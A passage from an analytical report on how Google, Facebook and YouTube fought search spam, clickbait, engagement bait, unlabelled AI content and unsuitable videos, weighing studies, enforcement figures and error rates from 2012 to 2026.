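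Victims' stories have the same weakness. A site manager commented on Google's disavow post that somebody had aimed 1,000 spam links at his site and that its daily visitors fell from 80,000 to 40,000 when Penguin launched. He may be right, but nobody outside Google could check whether the links caused the drop. On this evidence, rivals could probably hurt small, weak sites between 2012 and 2016, but how often they did is unknown. The 2016 change should have made such attacks mostly pointless. Search Engine Journal reports that Mueller has since said Google has no internal notion of "toxic" links and works hard to ignore bad ones, but outsiders can't inspect the system to check Google's account.

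### Counterfeit handbags

*Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014), from the University of California, San Diego, is the best measurement of how spammers adapt. It examines campaigns that promoted counterfeit luxury goods in search results from November 2013 to July 2014. Google released no Penguin update in those months, so the study shows Google's everyday enforcement.

The campaigns used doorways, pages that show keyword-filled text to Google's crawler and a shop to visitors. Some doorways ranked well because they linked to one another. Most sat on hacked sites and benefited from the reputation the owners had built.

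Every day, the researchers looked up 100 search terms for each of 13 brands and three product groups, such as watches, and collected the top 100 results. Their software visited each page both as a crawler and as a shopper and compared the responses. It found 2.7 million results that led to counterfeit stores through 27,000 doorways. In a sample of 1,800 results checked by hand, it had no false positives and missed 21 doorways. To find out who was behind the pages, the researchers labelled 491 pages by hand and trained a classifier on their HTML code, which traced 58% of the results to 52 campaigns.

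To estimate sales, they placed test orders and stopped before paying. The stores numbered their orders in sequence, so if one test order was number 500 and the next, a week later, was number 570, customers had started at most 69 orders in between. The method overstates sales because some shoppers also leave without paying, but it shows when business speeds up or slows down.

Drastic demotion seemed to work. In mid-December 2013, most results from KEY, the campaign with the most doorways, disappeared from the top 100, and about half of the rest carried Google's warning that the site might be hacked. Orders slowed soon afterwards, and the stores eventually stopped processing them, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether Google had demoted the doorways or KEY had stopped promoting them. Milder demotion may achieve little. Another campaign, MOONKIS, had almost no results in the top ten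 for most of March 2014 but hundreds further down, and its orders stayed high.

The warning labels reached too few results to matter much. Google labelled only 2.5% of the poisoned results, partly because it usually marked only a hacked site's home page, while the doorways were often on inner pages. Labelling every result from the same sites would have increased the number of labelled results by about half. Doorways had been active for 13 to 32 days on average before they were labelled, and shoppers could still click through afterwards.

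Brands went to court to seize the stores' domain names. Two firms acting for them obtained almost 40,000 domains in about two years, but the researchers saw only 290 seizures among roughly 7,500 stores, or 3.9%. They caution that their method was not meant to catch every seized domain. The seized stores had already appeared in search results for around two months. The campaigns soon replaced 187 of the 290 by pointing their doorways at new stores. This took an average of seven days after seizures by one firm and 15 days after seizures by the other. The brands later seized 81 of the replacements.

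When a brand seized a fake British Abercrombie store in February 2014, orders dropped at once, but within 24 hours the campaign behind it had redirected its doorways to a new domain. Orders at the campaign's other stores held steady. A fake Chanel store changed domains at the end of June, before its old domain was seized on 11 July. Over July and August, the store had 93,509 visits and some 620 orders, or about one for every 151 visits. A counterfeit handbag that sold for $250 typically cost $20 to make, so a single sale could pay for dozens of new domains. A seizure cost the brand 50 to 100 times as much as a domain cost the seller.

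Wang and colleagues recommend acting against whole campaigns instead of single stores or doorways. They also found that only three banks had processed payments for the 16 purchases the researchers made. Banks are much harder to replace than domains, so cutting off payments might have hurt the sellers more, though the study did not test this. *Juice* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2013), an earlier study of a network of hacked sites used for search spam, found surprisingly little turnover among the sites, which suggests that the network's operators had been under little pressure to adapt.

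### When cheating pays

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give a general theory of such adaptation. They describe a game between a Jury, which designs a classifier, and a Contestant, who knows the classifier and can change what it measures. If the Contestant's true features are *x*, changing them to *y* costs *c*(*x*, *y*). With *v* as the value of being accepted, and *f*(*y*) equal to 1 if the classifier accepts *y* and 0 if it does not, the Contestant chooses the *y* that gives the largest

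*v* × *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

People change what the classifier measures whenever the gain exceeds the cost. The Jury wants to judge the original *x* correctly, so it has to allow for these changes in advance.

Suppose that sites with at least 50 honest links deserve a top ranking, that the ranking is worth $200 and that a link costs $5. If Google sets the threshold at 50, every site with 11 to 49 honest links will buy the rest. Google can restore accuracy by raising the threshold to 89. A site with 49 honest links would then need 40 more, which would cost as much as the ranking is worth, while a site with 50 would need only 39 and come out $5 ahead. But deserving sites with fewer than 89 honest links would now have to buy links too, and spend up to $195 each.

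Google could punish buyers instead. Take a site that is ten links short under the original threshold. The links cost $50 and the ranking brings $200, so buying them yields $150. If Google catches a buyer with probability *p* and imposes a penalty worth $300, and the buyer keeps what the ranking earned until then, the expected profit is

200 − 50 − 300*p*

This is negative only if *p* is more than one half. For a seller with a disposable domain, the penalty is much smaller than $300. If replacing the domain costs $10, buying links is profitable even if Google is certain to catch him.

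If Google only ignores the bad links it detects, as it has mostly done since 2016, a buyer whose links are caught loses the $50 and never gets the $200. The expected profit is then 200 × (1 − *p*) − 50, and Google has to detect more than three-quarters of bought links to make buying unprofitable. Punishment can deter buyers with a less capable detector, but unlike ignoring links, it also lets a rival profit from sabotage. Suppose a rival would gain $100 from a competitor's fall and can buy enough bad links for $40, which is what TastyPlacement spent. The attack is profitable if Google catches and punishes the links more than 40% of the time. Any detection rate high enough to deter buyers in this example would therefore also make it profitable to frame a competitor.

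Real classifiers use many features at once, which makes the Jury's problem much harder. Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal methods for a class of simple cost functions, but showed that the general problem is intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a classifier that no small adjustment would improve takes too long in the worst case, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. The theory also assumes that contestants know the classifier. Google's secrecy makes cheating harder, but anyone with $40 and a spare website can run experiments.

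A fall in the cost of faking a signal matters most when it is very large. If links cost $5 each, $200 buys 40, and Google can correct for that by raising its threshold for the number of links. At TastyPlacement's price for forum links, $200 buys 280,000. Any threshold high enough to offset that many would shut out nearly every honest site, so Google can learn almost nothing from the number of such links.

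AI has done the same to text. A site with 500 readable, original articles on boilers used to be fairly good evidence that somebody knew the subject or had invested in it. At the one cent per page assumed earlier, those articles now cost $5. A ranking system can give more weight to things that AI doesn't make easier to get, such as a long record of satisfied customers or links from sites with a reputation to protect. But the counterfeiters didn't have to build a reputation, because they could hack a site that already had one.

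## Facebook's demotion of clickbait and copied posts, 2014–2026

The News Feed, the stream of posts that people see when they open Facebook, favoured posts that attracted clicks, likes and comments. Link spammers had to fake endorsements from other websites, but a publisher on Facebook could draw plenty of real clicks to a feeble article with a teasing headline. From 2014, Facebook introduced a series of rules against such tricks. Most of these rules demoted posts rather than removing them.

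### Clicks that readers regretted

El-Arini and Tang (2014) announced the first of these rules in *News Feed FYI* in August. They defined click-baiting as posting a link with a headline that urges people to click without telling them much about what they will see. People surveyed by Facebook preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read on 80% of the time. Clickbait had still ranked well because the feed's ranking counted clicks without measuring whether the article disappointed readers.

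Facebook looked at what people did after clicking rather than trying to read the headlines. It checked whether they spent time away from Facebook or came straight back, and compared the number of people who clicked with the number who liked, shared or commented. Suppose two articles get 10,000 clicks each. Readers of the first stay for two minutes and 500 of them like it, while most readers of the second return within five seconds and only 20 like it. Under the new rule, the second would appear lower in the feed.

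A publisher can't evade the time signal by rewording a headline, because disappointed readers still leave. But the signal can also count against honest work. Digiday, a trade publication, warned that it might penalize publishers who deliver news efficiently, since a reader may need only a few seconds for a short item. The analytics firm Chartbeat disagreed in *On the Facebook News Feed Algorithm Changes*, arguing that short articles would be fine. Facebook's announcement didn't include error rates, which could have settled the matter. Facebook told owners of Pages, the public profiles that businesses and publishers use, only that a "small set of publishers" might lose distribution over the next few months.

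### Upworthy fell too early

Facebook's clickbait rule does not explain most of the decline of Upworthy, a site that spread uplifting stories under teasing headlines. According to the site's own figures in WGBH's *Upworthy Was One of the Hottest Sites Ever* (2017), its monthly visitors fell from a peak of 87 million to 68 million in December 2013 and 49 million in January 2014. By November 2014 they were down to about 20 million. More than half of the loss had happened by January, seven months before Facebook announced the rule.

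Business Insider's *Facebook Changed How The News Feed Works* (2014) linked the fall to an earlier ranking change, in December 2013, that was supposed to favour "high quality" content over "meme photos". Other sites lost visitors at the same time. The comScore figures in Digiday's *Facebook withdrawal* show drops between November and January of 51% at Upworthy, 47% at Elite Daily, 22% at Vice and 16% at the Huffington Post. Meanwhile, monthly visits from Facebook to the magazine Mental Floss nearly doubled, from 1.9 million to 3.7 million (Poynter, 2014). Facebook seems to have moved traffic between publishers, and not always away from light entertainment.

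Upworthy's leaders rejected this explanation. They said traffic had risen abnormally in the autumn and was bound to fluctuate, and when it kept falling they blamed themselves, according to Benton Institute's *Upworthy's Traffic Is Still Headed Down* (2014). The decline may also have been the end of a fad. The August 2014 rule can explain at most the later part of the decline.

### A filter for headlines

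Two years later, Facebook said the rule had helped but Pages were still relying on clickbait. Peysakhovich and Hendrix (2016), in *News Feed FYI*, announced a classifier based on the headlines themselves. Staff first labelled tens of thousands of headlines as clickbait, considering whether each withheld information readers needed to understand the story and whether it exaggerated. A program then identified phrases common in clickbait and rare elsewhere, much as many email spam filters do.

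Some made-up numbers show how such a filter works. Suppose that 10,000 of 100,000 headlines are clickbait, and that "what happens next" appears in 4% of those but in only 0.1% of the rest. The phrase would occur in 400 clickbait headlines and 90 others, so a headline that contains it has an 82% chance of being clickbait. If an editor uses the same trick but writes "nobody expected the ending", the filter can't treat that phrase as a sign of clickbait until someone labels enough examples of it.

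The 2016 version demoted links from Pages and web domains that consistently posted clickbait, and the demotion ended if they stopped. This spared a newspaper that ran one clickbait headline, but it also let publishers use clickbait in moderation. *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines* (Babu, Liu and Zhang, May 2017) announced that Facebook would also judge individual posts. Digiday noted that the earlier rule targeted content farms and other disreputable publishers, while the new one could also punish bad headlines from premium publishers.

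Facebook also split its classifier in two after finding that it detected withheld information and exaggeration better separately. One of its examples, a headline claiming that ginger tea is the secret to everlasting youth, exaggerates but withholds nothing, and it shares few phrases with a teaser about something under a couch cushion. This time, the training set contained hundreds of thousands of headlines. Facebook began testing the system in other languages and was still adding languages, including Bengali, in December 2018.

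It is hard to say whether headlines became more honest or merely moved to wordings that the filter missed. HeraldNet's *You won't believe what Facebook is changing now* asserts that Facebook's push worked and that clickbait became much rarer, but it bases this on an impression rather than a count. None of Facebook's announcements compares the amount of clickbait before and after a rule. A proper test would have people rate random headlines from before and after a rule without knowing the dates or using Facebook's own phrase list. The best available evidence is that Facebook had to extend its rules twice in three years. That suggests publishers were adapting, though Facebook would also have had to extend the rules if its filter had always missed a lot of clickbait.

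### "LIKE this if you're an Aries!"

The 2014 rule treated likes and comments as signs that an article was worth reading, which gave publishers a reason to ask for them. In December 2017, *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* (Silverman and Huang, 2017) announced that Facebook would demote posts that goaded people into reacting, such as one asking people to like it if they were an Aries. Teams had sorted hundreds of thousands of posts to train a classifier to detect this kind of post. Facebook exempted requests for help, advice or recommendations, including appeals to find missing children or raise money.

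Facebook began demoting individual posts that week. Over several weeks, it phased in a stricter demotion for Pages that repeatedly begged for reactions, so that publishers had time to adapt. The rule at first covered only English, but by the end of June 2018 Facebook had extended it to 22 more languages. Facebook did not demote comments containing engagement bait until November 2018, or videos with spoken pleas until January 2019. Before those changes, a Page could avoid demotion by moving its request into a comment or saying it aloud in a video. Facebook did not report how many Pages did this.

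### When publishers lost the feed

On 11 January 2018, Facebook announced a much broader change. It would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and businesses, whatever their quality. It would also predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and rank those higher, according to the announcement quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Facebook Will Show Less Content From Publishers & Brands In News Feed*. Facebook had already promised in *Building a Better News Feed for You* (2016) that friends and family came first.

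Publishers could lose readers under Facebook's 2018 News Feed change without breaking any rule, since the change was not a crackdown on low-quality content. Nieman Lab's *Facebook drastically changes News Feed to make it "good for people"* (2018) reported that Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, warned Pages that they might see less reach and fewer visits to their sites. He said that Pages whose posts drew few reactions or comments could lose the most.

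LittleThings, which shared feel-good stories and videos, closed at the end of February, eliminating 100 jobs. Its executives told staff that the change had cut unpaid traffic by 75%, far more than any earlier update, according to Nieman Lab. NewsWhip's *Farewell to LittleThings* (2018) reports that the site had already lost more than 40% of its monthly users after another algorithm change in August 2017. The conservative news site Rare, which once had about 22 million visitors, also announced its closure after its traffic collapsed, according to CJR's *Another news site that relied on Facebook shuts down* (2018).

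Losses varied widely. Digiday's *Viral publishers see sharp engagement drops on Facebook* (2018) gives figures for several entertainment sites, and Gizmodo reports a figure for the magazine Slate. In *Facebook Friends?*, Gruen and Townes cite an average from Chartbeat and traffic data they collected from eight nonprofit news organisations, including ProPublica and The Marshall Project.

| Publisher | What changed | Period | Change |
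|---|---|---|---|
| LittleThings | Unpaid Facebook traffic | After the January change | −75% |
| Distractify | All monthly traffic | February 2017 to February 2018 | −84% |
| Slate | Visits from Facebook | About a year to mid-2018 | −81% |
| Publishers tracked by Chartbeat | Visits from Facebook | Early January to February 2018 | −6% |
| Eight nonprofit outlets | Users arriving from Facebook | Three months before and after | −30% to +54% |

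The January change caused less of the decline than the most dramatic figures suggest. In January, when the new ranking had been in place for at most three weeks, Distractify's traffic was already 78% lower than a year earlier. Slate's visits from Facebook had been falling since the start of 2017.

Facebook was extending its stricter demotion of engagement bait to Pages in the same weeks as the feed change, so either could explain why a viral publisher lost reach in early 2018. The nonprofit outlets are somewhat better evidence of the feed change's effect because they are unlikely to have used engagement bait. Three of them lost around 30% of their Facebook visitors, two lost around 10%, and the other three gained visitors. Gruen and Townes speculate that nonprofits fared better than Slate because readers, rather than the outlets' own Pages, shared many of their links. Eight outlets are too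 few to establish an average, and a single popular story could distort any of these figures.

### AI images for strangers

By 2023, Facebook's feed was also recommending posts from Pages that users did not follow, and spammers were using AI-generated images, which cost little to make, to reach those users. In *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (2024), Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein examined about 120 Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The images drew hundreds of millions of interactions. One post with an AI-generated image received 40 million views and was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023.

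Some of the Pages sent people to websites full of advertising, and others tried to sell products that did not exist. Many users commented as if the images were real. DiResta and Goldstein chose Pages that posted many AI images, so their study shows how widely such images could spread but not what share of the feed they accounted for.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, publishes a quarterly list of the most viewed content, but it covers very little of the feed. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the 20 most viewed web domains accounted for only about 0.3% of all feed views in the last quarter of 2025. A thousand small spam Pages could together reach far more people without any of them appearing on the list.

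### Copied posts and large numbers

Meta's *Cracking Down on Spammy Content on Facebook* (April 2025) announced that accounts using very long captions stuffed with hashtags, or captions unrelated to the post, would reach only their own followers and earn nothing from Facebook. Meta's example was a picture of a cute dog captioned with facts about aeroplanes. Networks that posted the same material from hundreds of accounts would also lose their income and might lose reach. These measures combine demotion with demonetisation, which matters for spammers who earn their money on Facebook itself.

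In July, Facebook extended the approach to accounts that repeatedly reused other people's work without credit or meaningful changes. It would reduce the reach of everything they posted and cut off their payments for a time, according to PPC Land's *Facebook introduces stronger measures against unoriginal content creators* (2025). Viet Nam News' *Facebook intensifies crackdown on unoriginal content to support real creators* reported that creators could use a dashboard to check how each post performed.

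In 2024, Meta removed more than 100 million fake Pages that followed other accounts to inflate follower counts, and over 23 million profiles that impersonated large content producers. In the first half of 2025, it removed about 10 million more impersonators and acted against 500,000 accounts for spammy behaviour. By the end of that year, it had removed more than 20 million impersonators, and reports of impersonation involving large creators had fallen by 33%, according to ProPakistani (2026).

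Removals therefore continued at about the same pace in the second half of 2025 as in the first. The drop in reports of fakes is more encouraging, but it covers only large creators. People may also report fewer fakes because they see fewer or because they have given up reporting. These counts come without figures for mistakes or reversals.

Facebook also announced that views of original Reels, its short videos, had roughly doubled between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. Net Influencer's *Facebook Updates Originality Guidelines, Adds Impersonation Detection Tools for Creators* reports that the company attributed the increase to its efforts to promote original work and limit copies. But if views of all Reels also doubled, the share going to original videos did not change. To show that the crackdown had worked, Facebook would need to publish that share, using one definition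 of "original" throughout.

### A label keeps its reach

The April 2025 rules did not mention AI. Social Media Today called this an apparent oversight, but observed that restricting AI posts might conflict with Meta's efforts to get people to use its AI tools. Meta explained that it was targeting "the behavior that's gaming distribution and monetization", which people can do with or without AI.

Meta tightened its AI rules for advertisers first. *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (Gupta, 2026) reports that from 1 June 2026, Meta scanned ads on Facebook and Instagram and automatically labelled those made or edited with generative AI, including other companies' tools. For ordinary posts, Meta still relied largely on creators to add the label.

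On 2 December 2026, Meta began limiting the reach of realistic AI images, video and audio that their creators had not labelled. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook expands AI disclosures* that Facebook now stops recommending such posts when it detects them, and restricts the whole profile or Page of repeat offenders. Pages that regularly show an AI-generated person must carry an "AI-generated Page" tag or lose reach. Obviously stylised work and minor edits are exempt, and labelling a post does not itself reduce its recommendations, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026).

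The rule targets concealment, not low quality or volume. The Pages that DiResta and Goldstein studied could label every image and keep posting. Meta says it wants to help people recognise AI-made media, and there is a good case for not treating AI use as spam. The distinction also suits Meta, which Harrison Dupré (2026) describes in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* as having remade itself around AI. In the summer of 2026, according to Hutchinson, Instagram let users opt out of AI remixes of their posts and withdrew a feature that let them make AI images of other people by mentioning their profiles.

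Owners get much more information under the new rule than they did under the old ones. The clickbait and engagement-bait announcements gave examples and general advice but did not promise to tell a Page that Facebook had demoted it, and neither did the April 2025 rules. Now Facebook notifies creators that it has limited a post's reach, and they can add the label or ask for a review. Some also get a warning before they publish. (EU law already required platforms to give reasons for demoting a user's content.)

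Letting creators add a label afterwards is fair to those who forgot, but it weakens the incentive to label in advance. Suppose a label puts off 10% of a post's recommended audience, and Facebook immediately detects 30% of unlabelled AI posts. A creator who labels every AI post in advance keeps 90% of the audience. One who adds labels only when caught keeps the full audience for 70% of posts and 90% of it for the rest, an average of 97%. Only the delay and the penalty for repeat offenders discourage creators from hiding their use of AI.

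Meta concedes that it cannot label all AI content. The totals it publishes in *Labeling AI Content* include only labelled posts, so they don't show how many AI posts it missed. They also don't show how often it mistakes a real photograph for an AI image. A photographer whose picture is misidentified can request a review, but could also make the picture eligible for recommendations again by falsely labelling it as AI-made.

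## YouTube's withdrawal of advertising from videos, 2017–2019

Facebook's rules mostly changed how many people saw a post. YouTube could also cut creators' income, because it sells the advertisements that run with videos and shares the money with creators in its partner programme. From 2017 it withdrew advertising from a wide range of videos but left them online. It was under pressure from advertisers, who did not want their brands beside certain videos.

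### Advertisers leave twice

In early 2017, journalists found big brands' advertisements running alongside extremist and antisemitic videos. AT&T, Johnson & Johnson and others suspended their spending, and creators called the resulting loss of income the "Adpocalypse". In March, YouTube (2017) announced that it would remove advertisements from more videos that people perceived as hateful or inflammatory, give advertisers more control over where their advertisements appeared, and speed up appeals.

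The next scandal concerned children. Video farms were using characters such as Spider-Man to attract young viewers to cheap videos with violent or sexual scenes. Facebook could detect clickbait partly because disappointed readers left, but a small child may watch a disturbing video to the end. In November, YouTube began removing such videos and channels, and some advertisers suspended their campaigns again after reports of predatory comments on videos of children.

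In a December 2017 letter, YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, complained of spammers whose videos "masquerade as family-friendly content" (YouTube, 2017). She promised stricter criteria for advertising, more manual curation and many more reviewers. She did not say how many videos or channels YouTube had removed, or how many of those removals were mistakes.

It is also unclear how well the purge worked. *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain* (Dunna, Keith and colleagues, 2022) cites later work by Papadamou and colleagues, who estimated a 1.3% to 3.5% chance that YouTube would recommend an inappropriate video to a toddler after a harmless one. Without the same measurement from before the purge, we can't tell from this estimate how much had changed.

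### The yellow icon

A classifier checks each new video against YouTube's guidelines for advertisers. YouTube's *Expanding the ability to appeal more videos* (2017) introduced icons that tell creators the result. A green icon means the video can earn money from the broadest set of advertisers. A yellow icon means it will carry few or no advertisements, though it can still earn a share of subscription income. Creators can request a human review of a yellow icon. The icons give creators more notice than owners of sites demoted by Panda received, but they do not show which scene or word caused the problem.

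A successful appeal can still come too late to save most of a video's income. Suppose a video draws 70,000 views in its first two days, 15,000 in the next three and 15,000 after that. At $4 per 1,000 views, it should earn its creator $400 from advertisements. But if the classifier gives it a yellow icon at the start and a reviewer reverses the decision after five days, it earns only $60 (ignoring the few advertisements that a yellow-icon video may carry). YouTube could count the mistake as corrected, but the creator would have lost 85% of the income.

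Creators can reduce the risk by uploading a video privately and publishing it once the check is complete. According to Dunna and colleagues, the classifier's first decision took 20 to 60 minutes in 2020. Waiting for an appeal as well is harder, especially for someone who comments on the day's news, because appeals can still take up to seven days, according to YouTube's *Submit an appeal for videos marked "Not suitable for most advertisers"*. Since March 2025, YouTube has sent some videos for a second review, possibly by a human, before deciding on a yellow icon. YouTube's *Understanding additional reviews for monetization* says that views peak just after publication and that the extra check can take up to 24 hours.

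YouTube also began a pilot that asked creators to rate their own videos. In 2019, it announced that it would extend the pilot to hundreds of thousands of partners the following year, and that its system would rely more on ratings from those who rated their videos accurately.

### A minimum size for earning money

In April 2017, YouTube began requiring channels to have 10,000 lifetime views before they could join the partner programme. In January 2018, it replaced that requirement with 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of watch time in the past 12 months (YouTube, 2018). It applied the new minimum to existing members on 20 February. The new minimum was much higher than the old one. Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh (2023) calculate in *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply* that a channel could have met the old requirement with about 83 hours of viewing, since a view counts after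 30 seconds.

YouTube said it wanted to keep out spammers and impersonators and to know more about a channel before letting it earn money. Google (2018) told advertisers that it would no longer accept channels "purely on views" but would also consider size, audience engagement and the creator's behaviour. With a smaller programme, YouTube could also do more manual checking.

According to YouTube, 99% of the affected channels had made less than $100 in the previous year, and 90% had made less than $2.50 in the previous month. YouTube called the number of affected channels "significant" but did not say how many there were. If there were a million, 10,000 of them would have earned at least $100 in that year.

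A size threshold requires no judgement of quality, so owners can check their own numbers and reviewers can't disagree about them. But it probably had low precision as a test for bad actors, because it excluded every small channel to exclude the spammers among them. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues point out that most creators who lost access had not posted problematic videos. The threshold also did nothing about large channels. That winter Logan Paul, a YouTube star, caused one of the worst scandals by showing the body of a man who had killed himself, and YouTube conceded that one large channel could affect how advertisers saw the whole site.

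The threshold can deter spammers even if it can't identify them. If an average view lasts four minutes, a channel needs 60,000 views to reach 4,000 hours, and at $4 per 1,000 views it forgoes $240 in revenue. An honest creator loses that money once, but a spammer loses it again each time YouTube closes a channel. A closed channel is therefore harder to replace than a link seller's $10 domain, unless the spammer can fake the numbers. *Behind the Tube* (2022), a study of exploitative ways to make money on YouTube, reports that there are ways around the entry requirements. Spammers can also reach the threshold by publishing in bulk, since 600 videos with 100 views each add up to 60,000 views.

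YouTube will double the watch-time requirement for new members to 8,000 hours in February 2027, with an alternative of 20 million views of short videos in 90 days. It says the minimum has to keep pace with the site's growth. Some creators blame low-quality AI videos instead, according to The Publish Press' *YouTube just made it twice as hard to monetize*. (YouTube's 2025 rule on inauthentic content, unlike the threshold, does judge the videos.)

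### Just below 1,000 subscribers

Abou El-Komboz and colleagues used the threshold to study what happens when creators lose their income. They compared German creators just below 1,000 subscribers with others just above, assuming that which side a creator fell on was close to random. The sample had 484 creators with between 900 and 1,200 subscribers.

Over the next six months, creators who lost access uploaded about 2.8 fewer videos a month than those who stayed, a large difference given the sample average of 3.2. The two groups' uploads had not differed significantly before the change. Videos by creators who lost access also had a share of likes 4.8 percentage points lower, though the evidence for this is weaker. More experienced creators accounted for most of the drop in uploads. Because small channels had earned so little, the researchers suspect that losing YouTube partner status mattered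 more than losing the money.

The comparison leaves out creators who had left YouTube by late 2020, about 46% of those in the original data, although a statistical correction for this did not change the results. It also does not separate honest creators from spammers, so some of the missing videos may have been ones YouTube did not want.

### How often was YouTube wrong?

In her December letter, Wojcicki admitted that YouTube gave some videos yellow icons by mistake. In April 2018, YouTube (2018) reported that a February update had cut switching between green and yellow icons by 90% and that appeals had fallen by 50% as a result. Less switching does not show that the icons were more accurate, because an icon that is always wrong never switches. YouTube had also removed small channels from the programme in February, so their owners no longer had any icons to appeal against, and it did not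 say in the announcement how much of the fall in appeals came from that.

By October, the icons had become 10% more accurate, according to Tubefilter's *Susan Wojcicki Says YouTube Update This Quarter Improved Monetization Icon Accuracy* (2018). That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate they were before. If the icons had been right 80% of the time, the new rate could be 88% (a tenth higher), 90% (ten percentage points higher) or 82% (a tenth fewer errors).

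Google's *Transparency Report* gives figures on appeals against the removal of videos, but not on appeals against yellow icons. YouTube does not appear to have published the share of demonetisation decisions that were overturned, either among those appealed or among all of them.

Dunna and colleagues estimated from outside the company how often videos lost their advertisements. In the summer of 2020, YouTube still ran advertisements only on videos whose creators shared the income, so the researchers could tell from the code of a video's page whether it was earning. Over seven weeks, they monitored 354,884 new videos from 9,695 channels, checking each at least every two hours. About 1,800 videos, or 0.5%, lost their advertisements after publication. Of these, 28% later got their advertisements back, excluding 84 videos that lost and regained them repeatedly.

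The researchers take this as a sign of many false positives. Some creators may have edited their videos instead of winning an appeal, and others who were wrongly penalised may never have appealed. The 0.5% also excludes every video that the classifier marked before publication. Another 11% of videos never carried advertisements, and 1.5% started without them and gained them later, but the researchers could not tell whether YouTube or the creator had made that choice.

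### Large and small channels

Creators had long suspected YouTube of favouring famous names. After the 2017 shooting in Las Vegas, the popular YouTuber Casey Neistat's video about it lost its advertisements, while Jimmy Kimmel's television monologue on the same subject kept them. Neistat thought the reason might be that Kimmel's network, ABC, sold its own advertisements. Channels with more than 100,000 subscribers also had a manager at YouTube whom they could ask for help. Dunna and colleagues cite earlier research that called this "tiered governance", with different treatment and policies for established media companies and amateurs. That research was based on interviews and 90 videos in which creators described their problems.

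Their own measurements fit that description:

| Subscribers | Videos that lost advertisements | Share of those that regained them | Median time from publication until they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 0.47% | 20% | 228 hours |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 0.49% | 30% | 133 hours |
| Over 1 million | 0.33% | 41% | 113 hours |

YouTube prioritizes high-traffic videos for human review, which limits the total income lost to mistakes but leaves small creators waiting. That may explain the delays, but it does not fully explain the different reversal rates, because small creators may appeal less often or the classifier may be right about them more often. The times include any hours when a video was still earning, so they overstate how long it went without advertisements.

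Demonetisation may also reduce creators' audiences. Kumar argues in *The algorithmic dance* that YouTube has little reason to recommend a video that earns it nothing. Dunna and colleagues compared each channel's views in the weeks before and after one of its videos lost advertisements. Views fell by 9.9% on average, while they rose by 1.9% at channels that had no such video. But this rests on 226 videos from only 109 channels. Among channels with 100,000 to a million subscribers, the gap was 30 percentage points, while smaller and larger channels showed no significant effect. Demonetisation may not have caused the fall, since whatever led the classifier to act could also have put viewers off.

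Researchers can't repeat the study in the same way, because in November 2020 YouTube began running advertisements on videos without giving their creators a share of the revenue. The results also may not describe 2017 or 2018, because YouTube relied more on automated enforcement during the pandemic.

### Complaints from LGBTQ creators

One creator reported giving the same video two titles, one with "gay couple" and one with "straight couple", and losing advertising only on the first. This single trial is weak evidence, because other creators found that an identical video could get different results on different uploads. In August 2019, a group of LGBTQ creators sued YouTube, alleging that it had demonetised and restricted their videos because of who they were and what they discussed.

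The court dismissed the case in January 2021, partly because the First Amendment binds the government and not private companies, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides With YouTube In 'Censorship' Suit By LGBT Content Creators*. In 2022 it dismissed an amended version with claims of false advertising and of discrimination under California law, but let the creators revise one contract claim, according to Law Street Media's *YouTube Secures Dismissal of Content Creators' Gender and Sexual Identity Discrimination Claims*. *Court Finally Rejects "Discrimination" Lawsuit Against YouTube*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the revised claim, which also failed, relied on wording that YouTube had apparently added only in 2021, after the creators sued.

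These rulings did not establish whether the classifier was biased. In a parallel suit alleging racial discrimination, Judge Vince Chhabria called algorithmic discrimination "certainly plausible" but found that the plaintiffs' allegations came nowhere near showing it, as MediaPost's *YouTube Prevails In Battle With Content Creators Who Alleged Discrimination* reports.

Dunna and colleagues found no sign that YouTube demonetised LGBTQ videos more often than other videos. Of 740 videos with LGBTQ-related words in their captions, 0.51% lost advertisements, about the same as the average. But that was only about four videos, so the true rate could be more than double the average. The researchers were more concerned about videos on Islam, of which 4.2% lost advertisements and hardly any regained them. They watched the most typical examples and could not see why YouTube had removed the advertisements.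 Basketball videos had an even higher rate, 6.4%, but many showed NBA footage that probably infringed copyright.

YouTube presents its rules as neutral between viewpoints. In a statement about Restricted Mode, an optional viewer filter, it acknowledged that applying rules without context could hide important content and promised to work on including LGBTQ stories. Frankfurt Kurnit's *LGBTQ Content Creators' False Advertising Claims Against YouTube Fail*, a law firm's commentary, notes that a plaintiff from the opposite end of the political spectrum had made similar complaints. It infers that YouTube's mistakes probably came from the difficulty of the task, not hostility. That is plausible, but a classifier can make more mistakes about one group without anyone intending it. Error rates by subject would help settle the question. Creators interviewed by Kingsley, Sinha and colleagues (2022),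 in *Give everybody [..] a little bit more equity*, asked for statistics on demonetisation and its errors.

### Income from elsewhere

*Content demonetisation and creators' participation* (Rasskazova, 2026) estimates that affected creators uploaded 10% fewer videos per week after YouTube responded to the first boycott. Other creators looked for income that YouTube did not control. *Staying for Discovery, Monetizing Elsewhere* (Andres, Elsas-Nicolle and colleagues, 2026) followed about 8,400 video creators from August 2017 to August 2018 on Patreon, where fans pay creators directly. Those with a link to YouTube began making more material for paying members without cutting back on free posts. Their membership income and number of patrons grew about 9% faster than those of similar creators without a link. The increase in paid material was largest among creators whose subjects had already put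 their advertising income at risk.

Creators whom YouTube had good reason to demonetise could also earn money from other sources. Fast Company Middle East describes a study in which 68% of channels with alt-right, "manosphere" or similar videos used at least one other source of income, compared with 56% of other channels. Demonetisation may not have caused that difference, but other income limits how much pressure YouTube can put on such channels by withdrawing advertisements alone.

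## Google's rules on unhelpful and mass-produced pages, 2022–2026

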